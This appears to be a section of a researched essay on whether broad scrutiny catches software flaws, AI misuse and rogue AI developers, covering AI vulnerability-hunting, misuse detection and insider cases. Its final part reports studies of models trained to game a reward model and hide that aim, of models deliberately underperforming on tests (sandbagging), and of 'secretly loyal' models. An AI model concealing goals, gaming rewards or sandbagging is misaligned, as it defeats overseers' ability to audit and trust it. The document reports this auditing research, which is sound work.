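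Successes like these don't show how many flaws the systems missed. A contest gives a better measure of that, because the organisers know where they put flaws. For the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the US military research agency DARPA put artificial flaws into real programs. The teams' systems found 54 of them in 63 challenges and repaired 43, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs.

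DARPA reports that the teams found 54 of the 63 flaws, or 86%, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The teams repaired 43 flaws, which is 80% of those they found and 68% of all 63, although DARpA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found. The 86% combines every team's finds, so a single system would probably have found fewer.

### Weaknesses that "have always existed"

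Few fields have had as much expert public scrutiny as cryptography, where a method earns trust by surviving repeated attempts to break it. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed".

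The companies did not name the affected methods, but they judged that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's newer standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described improved attacks on HAWK, a newer digital signature method, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

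The December discovery is stronger evidence against the many-eyes claim than Heartbleed is. Few people had a reason to reread OpenSSL's heartbeat code, whereas cryptographers look for exactly this kind of weakness and make their reputations by reporting one in a well-known method. Still, somebody may have found the weaknesses earlier and kept quiet.

### Finding mistakes and recognising malice

As far as anyone knows, all of these flaws were accidental, except those that DARPA inserted. AI is well suited to finding accidental flaws because they are common, so most alarms are real. Anthropic reports that by 2 November 2026, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the possible flaws its models had found in open-source software, and that 94.2% were genuine. Many such flaws are also easy to confirm, because triggering them crashes the program. Planted code is rare, though, and a crash wouldn't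 show that its author meant harm.

A model may not need to recognise malice to catch a planted flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake. A tool that finds mistakes could find it, and the maintainer would fix it without knowing it was planted. DARPA's result is encouraging because its flaws were deliberate too. But the organisers wanted a fair contest, and a malicious developer would presumably try harder to hide a flaw.

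Backdoors that contain no mistake need a different test. *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* describes one by the software company Quesma, which hid backdoors in programs such as web servers. It gave 26 models only the compiled versions, which are much harder to read than source code. The best models found just under half of the backdoors, and Quesma concluded that the approach was not ready for everyday use.

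The newest models in that ranking date from early 2026. A leading model from March 2025 had scored 21%, and Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessor at other security work, so current models would probably find more.

*Not In My Git Yard* tests Lily, an automatic detector that examines source code both when somebody proposes a change and when a project publishes a release. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models whether packages were malicious. The table gives the main results, and those for the Python packages come from the best model.

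| Test | Planted code caught | Harmless code flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 17% |
| Compiled programs, GPT-5.2 Codex | 46% | 0% |
| Lily, proposed changes | 90% | 0.2% |
| Lily, releases | 83% | 4.3% |
| Python packages, GPT-4.1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 93 |

Lily's results for proposed changes are impressive. If one change in 1,000 contained a backdoor, about 31% of Lily's alarms would be real, compared with 7% for Qu's tool. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) reports less useful results for releases. If one release in 1,000 were bad, only about 2% of the alarms would be real. This weakness is important because part of the xz backdoor was only in the packaged release.

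GPT-4.1's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sample had only ten malicious packages and 93 harmless ones. A model that catches only 75% of malicious packages would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. A model that wrongly flags 3% of harmless packages would also have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the 93, and 3% is thirty times the rate that PyPI's administrators had called too high.

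Most of the other models raised many false alarms. More than half the alarms were false in 51% of the combinations of model and settings that Ryan and colleagues tried.

Ryan and colleagues also asked the models to point out what made each package malicious. The models did fairly well with recognisable commands but missed 88% of the cases where harmless-looking features served as a decoy. The researchers explain that if code does what its documentation describes, a model can't tell a legitimate feature from a harmful one. Human experts had told Lin and colleagues much the same about judging a developer's intent.

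A trial on new packages gives a better idea of the daily workload. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector that examined 91,949 packages from PyPI over 37 days. It found about 2.5 malicious packages a day on average, though nobody knows how many it missed. It also raised an average of two false alarms a day, a rate of about 0.08%. That is only just below the rate the administrators had objected to, but somebody can easily check two false alarms a day.

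The security company Datadog reports that its AI reviewer caught every malicious change in its collection of known attacks on npm packages. Like Nealon's search for Jia Tan, this test used attacks that people had already discovered.

Researchers have tested AI thoroughly on accidental flaws and reasonably well on ordinary malware, though the Python malware was typically only 36 lines long. We can infer little from these results about whether AI would catch a trusted maintainer who does useful work for two years and then adds carefully disguised malicious code.

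### A thousand copies of the same reader

A thousand runs of one model are less varied than a thousand reviewers with different backgrounds. The copies can divide up the files, which avoids the gaps left when reviewers get bored or all read the same part of the program. But if the model is poor at recognizing a certain kind of flaw, all of its copies will probably miss it, and that shared weakness limits the chance of detection no matter how many times the model is run.

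Using models from several companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four possible answers, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

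These were not searches for flaws in code, and the 60% doesn't measure how often a second model misses what the first one missed. But similar errors could let many more flaws through. Suppose two models each miss 20% of planted flaws. Only 4% of the flaws escape both models if their misses are unrelated, but 10% do if the second model misses half of what the first misses.

Real searches suggest that different AI systems still find different flaws. AISLE found six flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had found none, according to a September 2026 headline on AISLE's site. Months after Carlini and colleagues had searched FFmpeg, AISLE found serious flaws in it, including one that was 19 years old. Anthropic's list of published finds includes a critical flaw in OpenSSL, which AISLE had searched thoroughly.

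These comparisons are not quite fair, because Anthropic had found many possible flaws that it had not yet checked or reported, and these may have included some of AISLE's finds. But Anderson's observation that different testers find different bugs seems to apply to machines too.

### More for people to read

AI-written reports can also waste the time of the people who check them. In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, wrote that about a fifth of the security reports he had received that year were AI-written nonsense. About 5% of all the reports described a genuine vulnerability. Three or four people typically looked at each report, sometimes for hours. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports, hoping to remove the incentive to send worthless ones.

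The reports have improved since then, but checking them still takes a lot of time. Stenberg wrote in the spring of 2026 that the nonsense had given way to a flood of reports, many of them really good. In May, Anthropic reported that several other maintainers were severely short of time and that some had asked the company to send its findings more slowly. A false report takes a maintainer an hour or two to check, and a genuine one also has to be fixed.

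AI also increases the amount of code that needs checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed changes per developer did double, and the share later reversed did not rise. This is reassuring about ordinary quality, but if the share of bad changes stays the same while the total doubles, twice as many bad changes get in. People also reverse only the changes whose problems they notice, so the reversal rate can't show whether reviewers missed more hidden flaws.

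If the same people have to review twice as many changes, each change gets half as much of their time. Paul and colleagues found that reviewers were more likely to catch a security flaw when the review took longer. Machines can take over some of the reading. AISLE reports that its system caught six mistakes in OpenSSL's new code before they reached a release. But if a project uses the same AI to write and review its changes, the AI may overlook the same flaws in both steps.

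### Thousands of reports, hundreds of repairs

By November 2026 most of the flaws that Anthropic had found in open-source software were still waiting for somebody to check, report or fix them:

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

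Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Nearly two-thirds of the reports had gone to them without a check by an outside firm, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

In June, Schneier (2026) found it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had been fixed, and criticised Anthropic for withholding details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic sensibly gives maintainers time to make repairs before it publishes details, but until then outsiders have to trust much of what it says. The number of repairs has risen since June, but much more slowly than the number of reports.

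Other people may find a flaw while it waits in the queue. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had already fixed by the time Anthropic reported them. Somebody well-meaning found those flaws first, but an attacker could have found them instead.

Large companies can repair their software faster, but haste causes its own problems. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). One security executive told Reuters, the newspaper's source, that companies were installing emergency repairs in essential systems within hours, often without full testing.

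That month, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two US government agencies within about a week. The causes were still unclear, but experts and officials thought hurried repairs were probably a major factor. The US government saw no sign that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

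Not every flaw needs urgent repair. Companies and researchers disclosed about 100,000 flaws in 2026, and attackers are known to have used 1,363 of them, or 1.4%. But it is hard to tell in advance which ones they will use. Installing every repair immediately also conflicts with the advice to wait before installing a new version in case somebody has planted malicious code in it. While people wait, their computers keep any accidental flaws that the new version repairs.

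### Who gains more?

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help, though nobody was actively defending it. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program and had a working attack the next morning. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

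Carlini and colleagues nevertheless expect defenders to gain more in the long run. People once worried that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but projects now use them routinely to find their own bugs. Defenders can also search their code before they publish it, and Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview before most other people. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told Reuters that AI helps attackers but is more valuable to defenders. Anthropic sells these models and Neuberger works for a venture capital firm, so neither is neutral, but the repairs to Firefox and OpenSSL did happen.

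The race that Härtig and colleagues modelled suggests that defenders' success depends less on how fast they find flaws than on how fast they repair them. If attackers have a 1% chance per day of finding a flaw and defenders have a 10% chance, the defenders find it first about 91% of the time. If AI makes both sides five times as likely to find it each day, the figure is still about 90%. But the model assumes that defenders repair a flaw within a day of finding it, and Anthropic found that a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average. If AI raises the attackers' daily chance from 1% to 5%, their chance of finding the flaw during those two weeks rises from 13% to 51%. Better tools on both sides therefore favour attackers as long as repairs remain slow.

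Better searching for planted flaws helps only the defenders, though AI may help the attacker write the flaw. The 50 reviewers in the earlier example had a 14% chance of catching a planted flaw within 30 days. Adding a model with an independent 50% chance of flagging the flaw when it arrives would raise that to 57%, if someone took the alarm seriously.

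## Do the many good users of AI protect against the few who misuse it?

The many good users of AI can do little to catch the few who misuse it, because they can't see what other people ask an AI to do. When someone uses a chatbot to prepare a fraud, the company that runs the chatbot or the victims may notice, but the company's honest customers won't. Good users can still help by using AI to strengthen defences, which works better against some harms than others.

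### Good AI against bad AI

Two leading figures at Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, have made the best-known versions of the argument that the many good users of AI protect against the few bad ones. In a March 2024 interview, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, agreed that people are "fundamentally good" and described the concentration of power in a few companies' closed systems as "a much bigger danger than everything else", according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. In other interviews from that time, he predicted that well-meaning people would have better AI than anyone who misused it, and compared this better AI to a police force or an army.

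In a July 2024 essay quoted in Time, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, made a similar argument for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He used the many-eyes claim to address accidental harm, writing that open-source software has historically been more secure because more people can examine it. On deliberate harm, he wrote that if everyone has similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power "will be able to check bad actors with less compute".

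Good users might protect against misuse in two ways. Somebody might notice each misuse and stop it, as a moderator removes a fraudulent advertisement. Or defences might be so strong that most misuse fails even if nobody identifies the person behind it, as a spam filter can block spam without identifying the sender. Having more computing power than attackers helps with the second only if defenders can turn it into protection faster than attackers turn theirs into harm.

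Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a US policy specialist, replied in Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) supports him, describing an espionage operation, linked to Russia, that used Anthropic's Claude models against more than 20 organisations, many in Ukraine. The same report casts doubt on Zuckerberg's expectation that bad actors would be less sophisticated than those policing them. It describes a single activist hacker who sustained a campaign against several organisations. A year earlier, that campaign would have needed a team of skilled people.

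### Attack and defence at different scales

Better AI on both sides could favour either the attacker or the defender. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied the more general question of who gains when both sides invest more. They found that attackers tend to gain at first and defenders later. In one of their examples, an invader and a defender each have only a few soldiers, so the defender can't guard every part of the border and the invader can walk through a gap. As both armies grow, the defender eventually has enough soldiers to cover the whole border.

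Software flaws can follow the same pattern. Suppose that a program has 20 flaws and that attackers and defenders search equally hard and independently, so each side finds the same share q of them. The chance that attackers find a particular flaw and defenders miss it is q(1 − q). The attackers need only one such flaw, so their chance of success is

1 − (1 − q(1 − q))^20

| Share of flaws each side finds | Attackers' chance of success |
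|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

The danger is greatest when attackers and defenders are both moderately good at searching for flaws. When both search poorly, attackers usually find nothing, and when both search extremely well, defenders have already found almost everything. The middle stage can last a long time because the remaining flaws get harder to find. Going from 50% of flaws found to 99% takes nearly seven times as much searching.

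Zuckerberg expects the defenders to have more computing power. If defenders can search ten times as much as attackers, the attackers' chance of success peaks at about 51%, when the attackers find about 9% of the flaws. That is a large improvement on 99.7%, but defenders could still lose about half the time.

In this model, defenders repair every flaw they find before anyone can use it, but by November 2026 maintainers had repaired only about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Programmers also keep adding new flaws, which moves a program back up the table. And when the target is a person, such as someone lonely who might trust a charming stranger, defenders have no list of flaws to work through and no update to install.

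### When one person is enough

Some harms might be so large that a single failure by defenders would be catastrophic. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home from common materials. Even if almost everyone refused, the few who didn't would be enough to destroy cities.

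Bostrom argued that nobody can be confident that such a technology doesn't exist, though he did not claim that it does. He also argued that a world with little ability to police individuals would be in serious trouble if one turned up. The remedies he considered include monitoring everyone's activities in detail, which he acknowledged would be dangerous in itself.

In such a world, the proportion of good people matters much less than the number of bad ones. If one person in 100 million would cause a catastrophe once AI made it possible, a service with 50 million users would have a 39% chance of including at least one such person, and a service with 500 million users would have a 99% chance. The ratio of good users to bad ones is the same in both, but the larger service is more dangerous unless its extra users also help to prevent attacks.

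Good intentions may not be enough either. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg considered a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody. Each judges independently whether the step would do more good than harm. If it would do more harm, the many-eyes formula also applies to mistakes. Adding people makes it more likely that somebody notices a flaw, but also that somebody misjudges the step and takes it.

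Suppose that releasing an AI model's parameters would do more harm than good, but each company able to release them has a 16% chance of concluding the opposite. The chance that at least one company releases them is 58% with five companies (1 − 0.84⁵) and 97% with twenty. The company that does so will usually be the one that most overestimated the benefits, and it can't take the parameters back once people have downloaded them.

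The three philosophers suggest that people in this position should talk to each other first, or go along with the group even when they disagree with it. If a majority of the five companies had to approve the release, the chance of a harmful one would fall from 58% to about 3%, as long as their mistakes were unrelated. But if each member has a veto, the curse works in reverse, and one overly pessimistic member can block something useful. A malicious person also won't accept the result of a vote.

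LeCun's belief that people are fundamentally good doesn't show that good users will protect against misuse of AI, because a few people aren't good and some of those who are will be wrong.

How much this matters depends on how many of AI's harms resemble those Bostrom describes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against its risks. Resilience is society's ability to absorb a harm and recover. Even if nobody has caught the culprit, a company with good backups can restore its files after an attack, a bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment, and a newspaper can withdraw a fake article.

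Resilience works well against fraud, propaganda and most computer crime, where one successful attack does limited damage and victims can learn from it. It works much less well against a man-made pandemic, because recovery would begin after many people had died. Later barriers, such as screening DNA orders, matter more there. Bostrom's argument and the case for resilience are compatible, since they mostly concern different harms. The dispute is over how far AI will enable one person to cause the worst of those harms, and past cases can't settle that.

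### Who can see misuse?

Normally only the user and the company that runs the service can see a chatbot conversation, whereas anybody can read the code of an open-source program such as OpenSSL. So the company may be the only one watching for misuse, however many honest customers it has.

AI companies use automated systems to check conversations for signs of prohibited use, and employees then review some of the flagged accounts. They may warn or ban the user, or tell the police. Companies also employ investigators to look for organised groups. Both methods helped identify a set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for computer-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

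An AI company can sometimes see things that nobody else can. An editor who receives an article from an invented journalist sees one name and one text, while the company whose chatbot helped write it may see the same people working under several names. But the company can't see what users do with the answers outside the chat or what they ask other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that misuse is seldom confined to one platform and that people may use different models at different stages of an operation. OpenAI's October 2025 report had already described a growing number of such cases.

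DNA companies have the same problem, and sharing information helps both them and AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run romance, investment and gambling scams and to impersonate police. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. The scammers' messages suggest that they may have contacted hundreds of people, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI couldn't confirm the losses.

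### Fake journalists and unwitting researchers

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts belonging to two propaganda operations. In one of them, people in Iran used seven invented journalists to offer websites articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. The articles that OpenAI found dated from July 2025 to October 2026.

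These fake journalists were therefore publishing for about 15 months. One outlet, the Middle East Monitor, ran at least 21 articles by four of them, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Thousands of people may have read these articles, but a reader has little chance of noticing that a competent article has an invented author. Another outlet, Daily Kos, lets anyone post in its community section without staff review beforehand.

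The Russian operation set up a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local people to staff it. OpenAI believes these recruits did not know who they were working for. The operators also reported posing as an education authority in Peru and tricking schools into holding events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. A member of the European Parliament responded publicly to a Polish news report about one of the events.

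The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut "helped get them caught". It was a mistake that more careful people might have avoided, like the slow code in the xz backdoor. Operators who wrote their own reports would have given OpenAI less to find.

People who would object to a fraud may also never come across it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) exposed accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which described itself as a community of experts in Israel. Its website listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute.

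Anthropic's report, published in September, covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It gives the length of some operations:

| Activity | Scale | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Articles by invented journalists (OpenAI) | Nearly 100 articles | About 15 months |
| One activist hacker's campaign (Anthropic) | About 140,000 records taken from one victim | A month |
| Attacks by a criminal group using a stolen key to an AI service (Anthropic) | Several organisations | About three weeks |
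| Attacks on AI companies by one criminal group (Anthropic) | About 30 companies | About four days |

These figures measure how long the activity lasted, which is not exactly how long the company failed to notice it. The Iranian operators may have started using ChatGPT some time after their first article. But harm can happen quickly, and in one case in Anthropic's report, criminals stole a company's data in bulk within hours of first getting into its systems. A ban after three weeks would be too late to prevent such a theft, although it would stop the next attack.

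### Cases that nobody reports

Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found, so they can't show what most misuse looks like. Neither company's report can include misuse the company missed. When OpenAI published an early report of this kind in 2024, Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University warned people in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* not to "over-index" on it.

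Outsiders can't calculate a detection rate from the companies' reports. More bans could mean more misuse, better detection or a lower threshold for banning people. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have reasons to show that their models are powerful and that their safeguards work. The reports are still useful, and journalists and researchers have confirmed parts of them.

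A test like the one Esvelt's team ran on DNA companies would give a better measure. Trusted outsiders could pose as people planning misuse, with an AI company's permission but without its reviewers' knowledge, and count how many of them were warned, banned or reported to the police. The results would also show which step fails. In the best-known case of AI misuse in 2026, the misuse was noticed, but a later step failed.

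### Banned in June, reported in February

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then killed five children and a teacher at a local school before taking her own life, according to DW. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reported that the company had considered telling the police at the time but decided against it.

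O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system had detected the user's account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had then examined it. They banned the user but found no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required before referring anyone to the police. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the user had described gun violence and that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities.

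The system worked until the reporting step. Software flagged the account, people confirmed that it broke the rules, and a group of employees discussed what to do. Nobody was silently hoping that a colleague would report it, so this was not quite the volunteer's dilemma. As far as the public record shows, the employees applied OpenAI's threshold for telling the police. The decision depended on that threshold, so adding more reviewers would probably have made no difference.

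CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, notes that the attacker kept using ChatGPT after OpenAI banned her. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered her second account only after her name became public. Banning her without reporting her may even have left OpenAI knowing less about her, because what she wrote next was no longer connected to the account it had flagged.

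There were reasons for a high threshold. Many people write about violence because they are working on a novel, are angry or need help. A check that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of a service's 500 million users would produce 5,000 false alarms. A visit from armed police can be dangerous, and people in distress may stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect the police to come. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist argues for more openness about how companies make these decisions instead of more reports to the police. He quotes OpenAI's standard as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

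But about a dozen employees had already discussed this account, which set it apart from the thousands of alarms that nobody read. Presumably far fewer cases reach such a discussion than a machine flags. Sending more of the discussed cases to a specialist, or asking the police a question before making a formal report, would be much less of a burden than reporting everyone the machine flags.

OpenAI has since changed its rules. O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and that the company may refer someone to the police even if the conversation does not reveal a target, method and time. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of how sensitive its automated systems are. It had made some of these changes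 before the shooting, but did not answer when Global News asked for the date.

In March, Solomon said that OpenAI would also apply the new standards to old cases. OpenAI did not specifically confirm this to the technology site BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). Such a review could matter a great deal because it would cover people OpenAI has already flagged and banned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

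The province sued OpenAI in California in September. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, could have prevented the attack. That is possible, but nobody can know what the police would have done with a report in June, months before the February attack. The conversations would help people judge, but the province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to hand them over (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). At the end of October, OpenAI was also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*).

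### Models without a watcher

If the attacker had used an open-weight model on her own computer, OpenAI's system would have had nothing to flag. The developer of such a model does not see how people use their copies, can't ban anyone and can't recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Zuckerberg accepts this in his essay and relies on governments and companies to stop misuse by other means.

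Companies that run closed AI services may also lose the ability to monitor them for misuse. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that in August 2026, Zuckerberg called for a private mode for AI agents that "even Meta or any other service provider" could not see into. He also announced that Meta would again release some open-weight models. There is a good case for privacy. Meta's current rules let it train its AI on nearly everything people say to the AI, and monitoring that finds swindlers could also help a government find dissidents. But a company can't report a conversation it can't see, and most of the people who lose that protection didn't choose the private mode.

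The remaining watchers, including messaging services, banks, email providers, editors, DNA companies, the police and the victims, see the results of misuse rather than the request to the model. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defences against misuse should be at this later stage. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can see that the sender has written to thousands of strangers and that the link leads to a fake bank.

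The Cambodian case supports this argument, since WhatsApp would have been able to spot the scammers' messages whichever model had written them. These watchers work best against harms that involve many victims or pass through a large company. They have less to notice when an attacker needs to contact fewer people before the harm happens. Someone who plans an attack alone may be visible only to family, friends and teachers, who would have to recognise the danger without seeing what that person had asked the model.

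## Would a rogue AI developer be noticed?

People would probably notice a rogue employee at an AI company within hours if the damage showed in the company's product, but it could take them more than a year if it didn't. A whole project run in secret could last longer, because nearly everyone who sees it is part of it. The evidence on both is thin, because few insider cases at AI companies have become public, most of them through the companies' own statements, and the most useful precedent for a large secret project is a Soviet weapons programme.

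### Hours, months and a year and a half

The fastest discovery was at Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. At about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the instructions that xAI gives its chatbot Grok on the social network X. For a few hours that day, Grok kept talking about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when someone asked for a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The next day, xAI said that somebody had bypassed its review process for such changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

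Users had caught another change in February, when they found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an unauthorised change that time too, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The company named nobody in either case, so outsiders have no evidence beyond its own statements that no one in charge had approved the changes. After the May incident, xAI published Grok's instructions. Anyone can now check them for odd changes, but they reveal little about how xAI trained the model.

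ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, says an intern tampered with the training runs of one of its research teams in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy about how the team shared out resources. The company dismissed him in August and later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). There is no public record of a ruling, so these remain allegations.

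ByteDance confirmed the intern's dismissal only in October, after posts about it had spread on Chinese social media, Fortune (2024) reported. According to Futurism, the company said the intern had not affected its commercial projects or its large models. Without the social media posts, the public might never have heard of the case, and other companies may have dismissed people just as quietly.

Linwei Ding's case took much longer to come to light. Ding, an engineer who worked on Google's AI data centres, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. The Wire China reports, from evidence at his trial, that by December 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,200 documents and Google's security staff had noticed 66 of them. An investigator questioned Ding by video, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and closed the case. About three weeks later,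 someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented his own start-up to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his access within about an hour and then found the rest of the uploads.

When prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, a Google spokesman said the company had "strict safeguards" and had discovered the theft after an investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets while working with* (2024). He did not mention that the decisive investigation had begun with a tip. The spy Ana Montes had also passed an interview before a second clue exposed her.

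| Case | What showed | Who noticed | Time undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Strange public answers | Users | Hours |
| Grok, February 2025 | Instructions that users could get Grok to display | Users | Probably days |
| ByteDance, 2024 | Disturbed training runs | People at ByteDance | Up to three months |
| Google, 2022–2023 | Nothing in Google's products | Somebody outside Google | 19 months |

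Google's software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, or some 3.5 billion over those 19 months, and Ding's documents made up roughly one in three million of these. A filter that wrongly flagged only one harmless event in 100,000 would have raised 60 false alarms a day. Counting each person's uploads might have worked better, because Ding uploaded nearly 600 documents in the first three months, and presumably few of his colleagues did anything similar.

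A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft Of*). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding had meant to benefit China's government, but upheld the others (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

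Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge found the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft. If Google missed most of this theft for 19 months, it might have taken longer to notice a careful one.

### Four teams and a hidden aim

A malicious developer could also build a hidden aim into a model itself. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) calls a model secretly loyal if it advances the interests of a particular person, company or country without its users or auditors knowing. The paper notes that one widely used model systematically looked up one person's views before answering some political questions. This sounds like Grok 4. In July 2025, users could see on their screens that it was searching for Musk's opinions. xAI said it had not intended this and changed the model's instructions.

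Other hidden aims might produce no such obvious signs. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find one. They trained a model to seek high scores from the automated system that rates answers during training, even where that system favors silly things. For example, the model would put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. It also learned not to admit to this aim. Four teams then examined the model without being told what the aim was. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found it. The fourth team, which could only put questions to the model much as a customer would, failed.

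This result alone is weak evidence that access made the difference. Even if access didn't matter and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. But there is good reason to think access did matter, because teams that see only a model's ordinary answers will all miss an aim that leaves no recognisable trace in them, however many teams there are. Training data is a different kind of evidence, and in this case it contained documents about the preferences the model had learned to satisfy.

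*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test run by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did worse on tests than they could. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had 160 working hours to tell them apart. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly accusing all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, it got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

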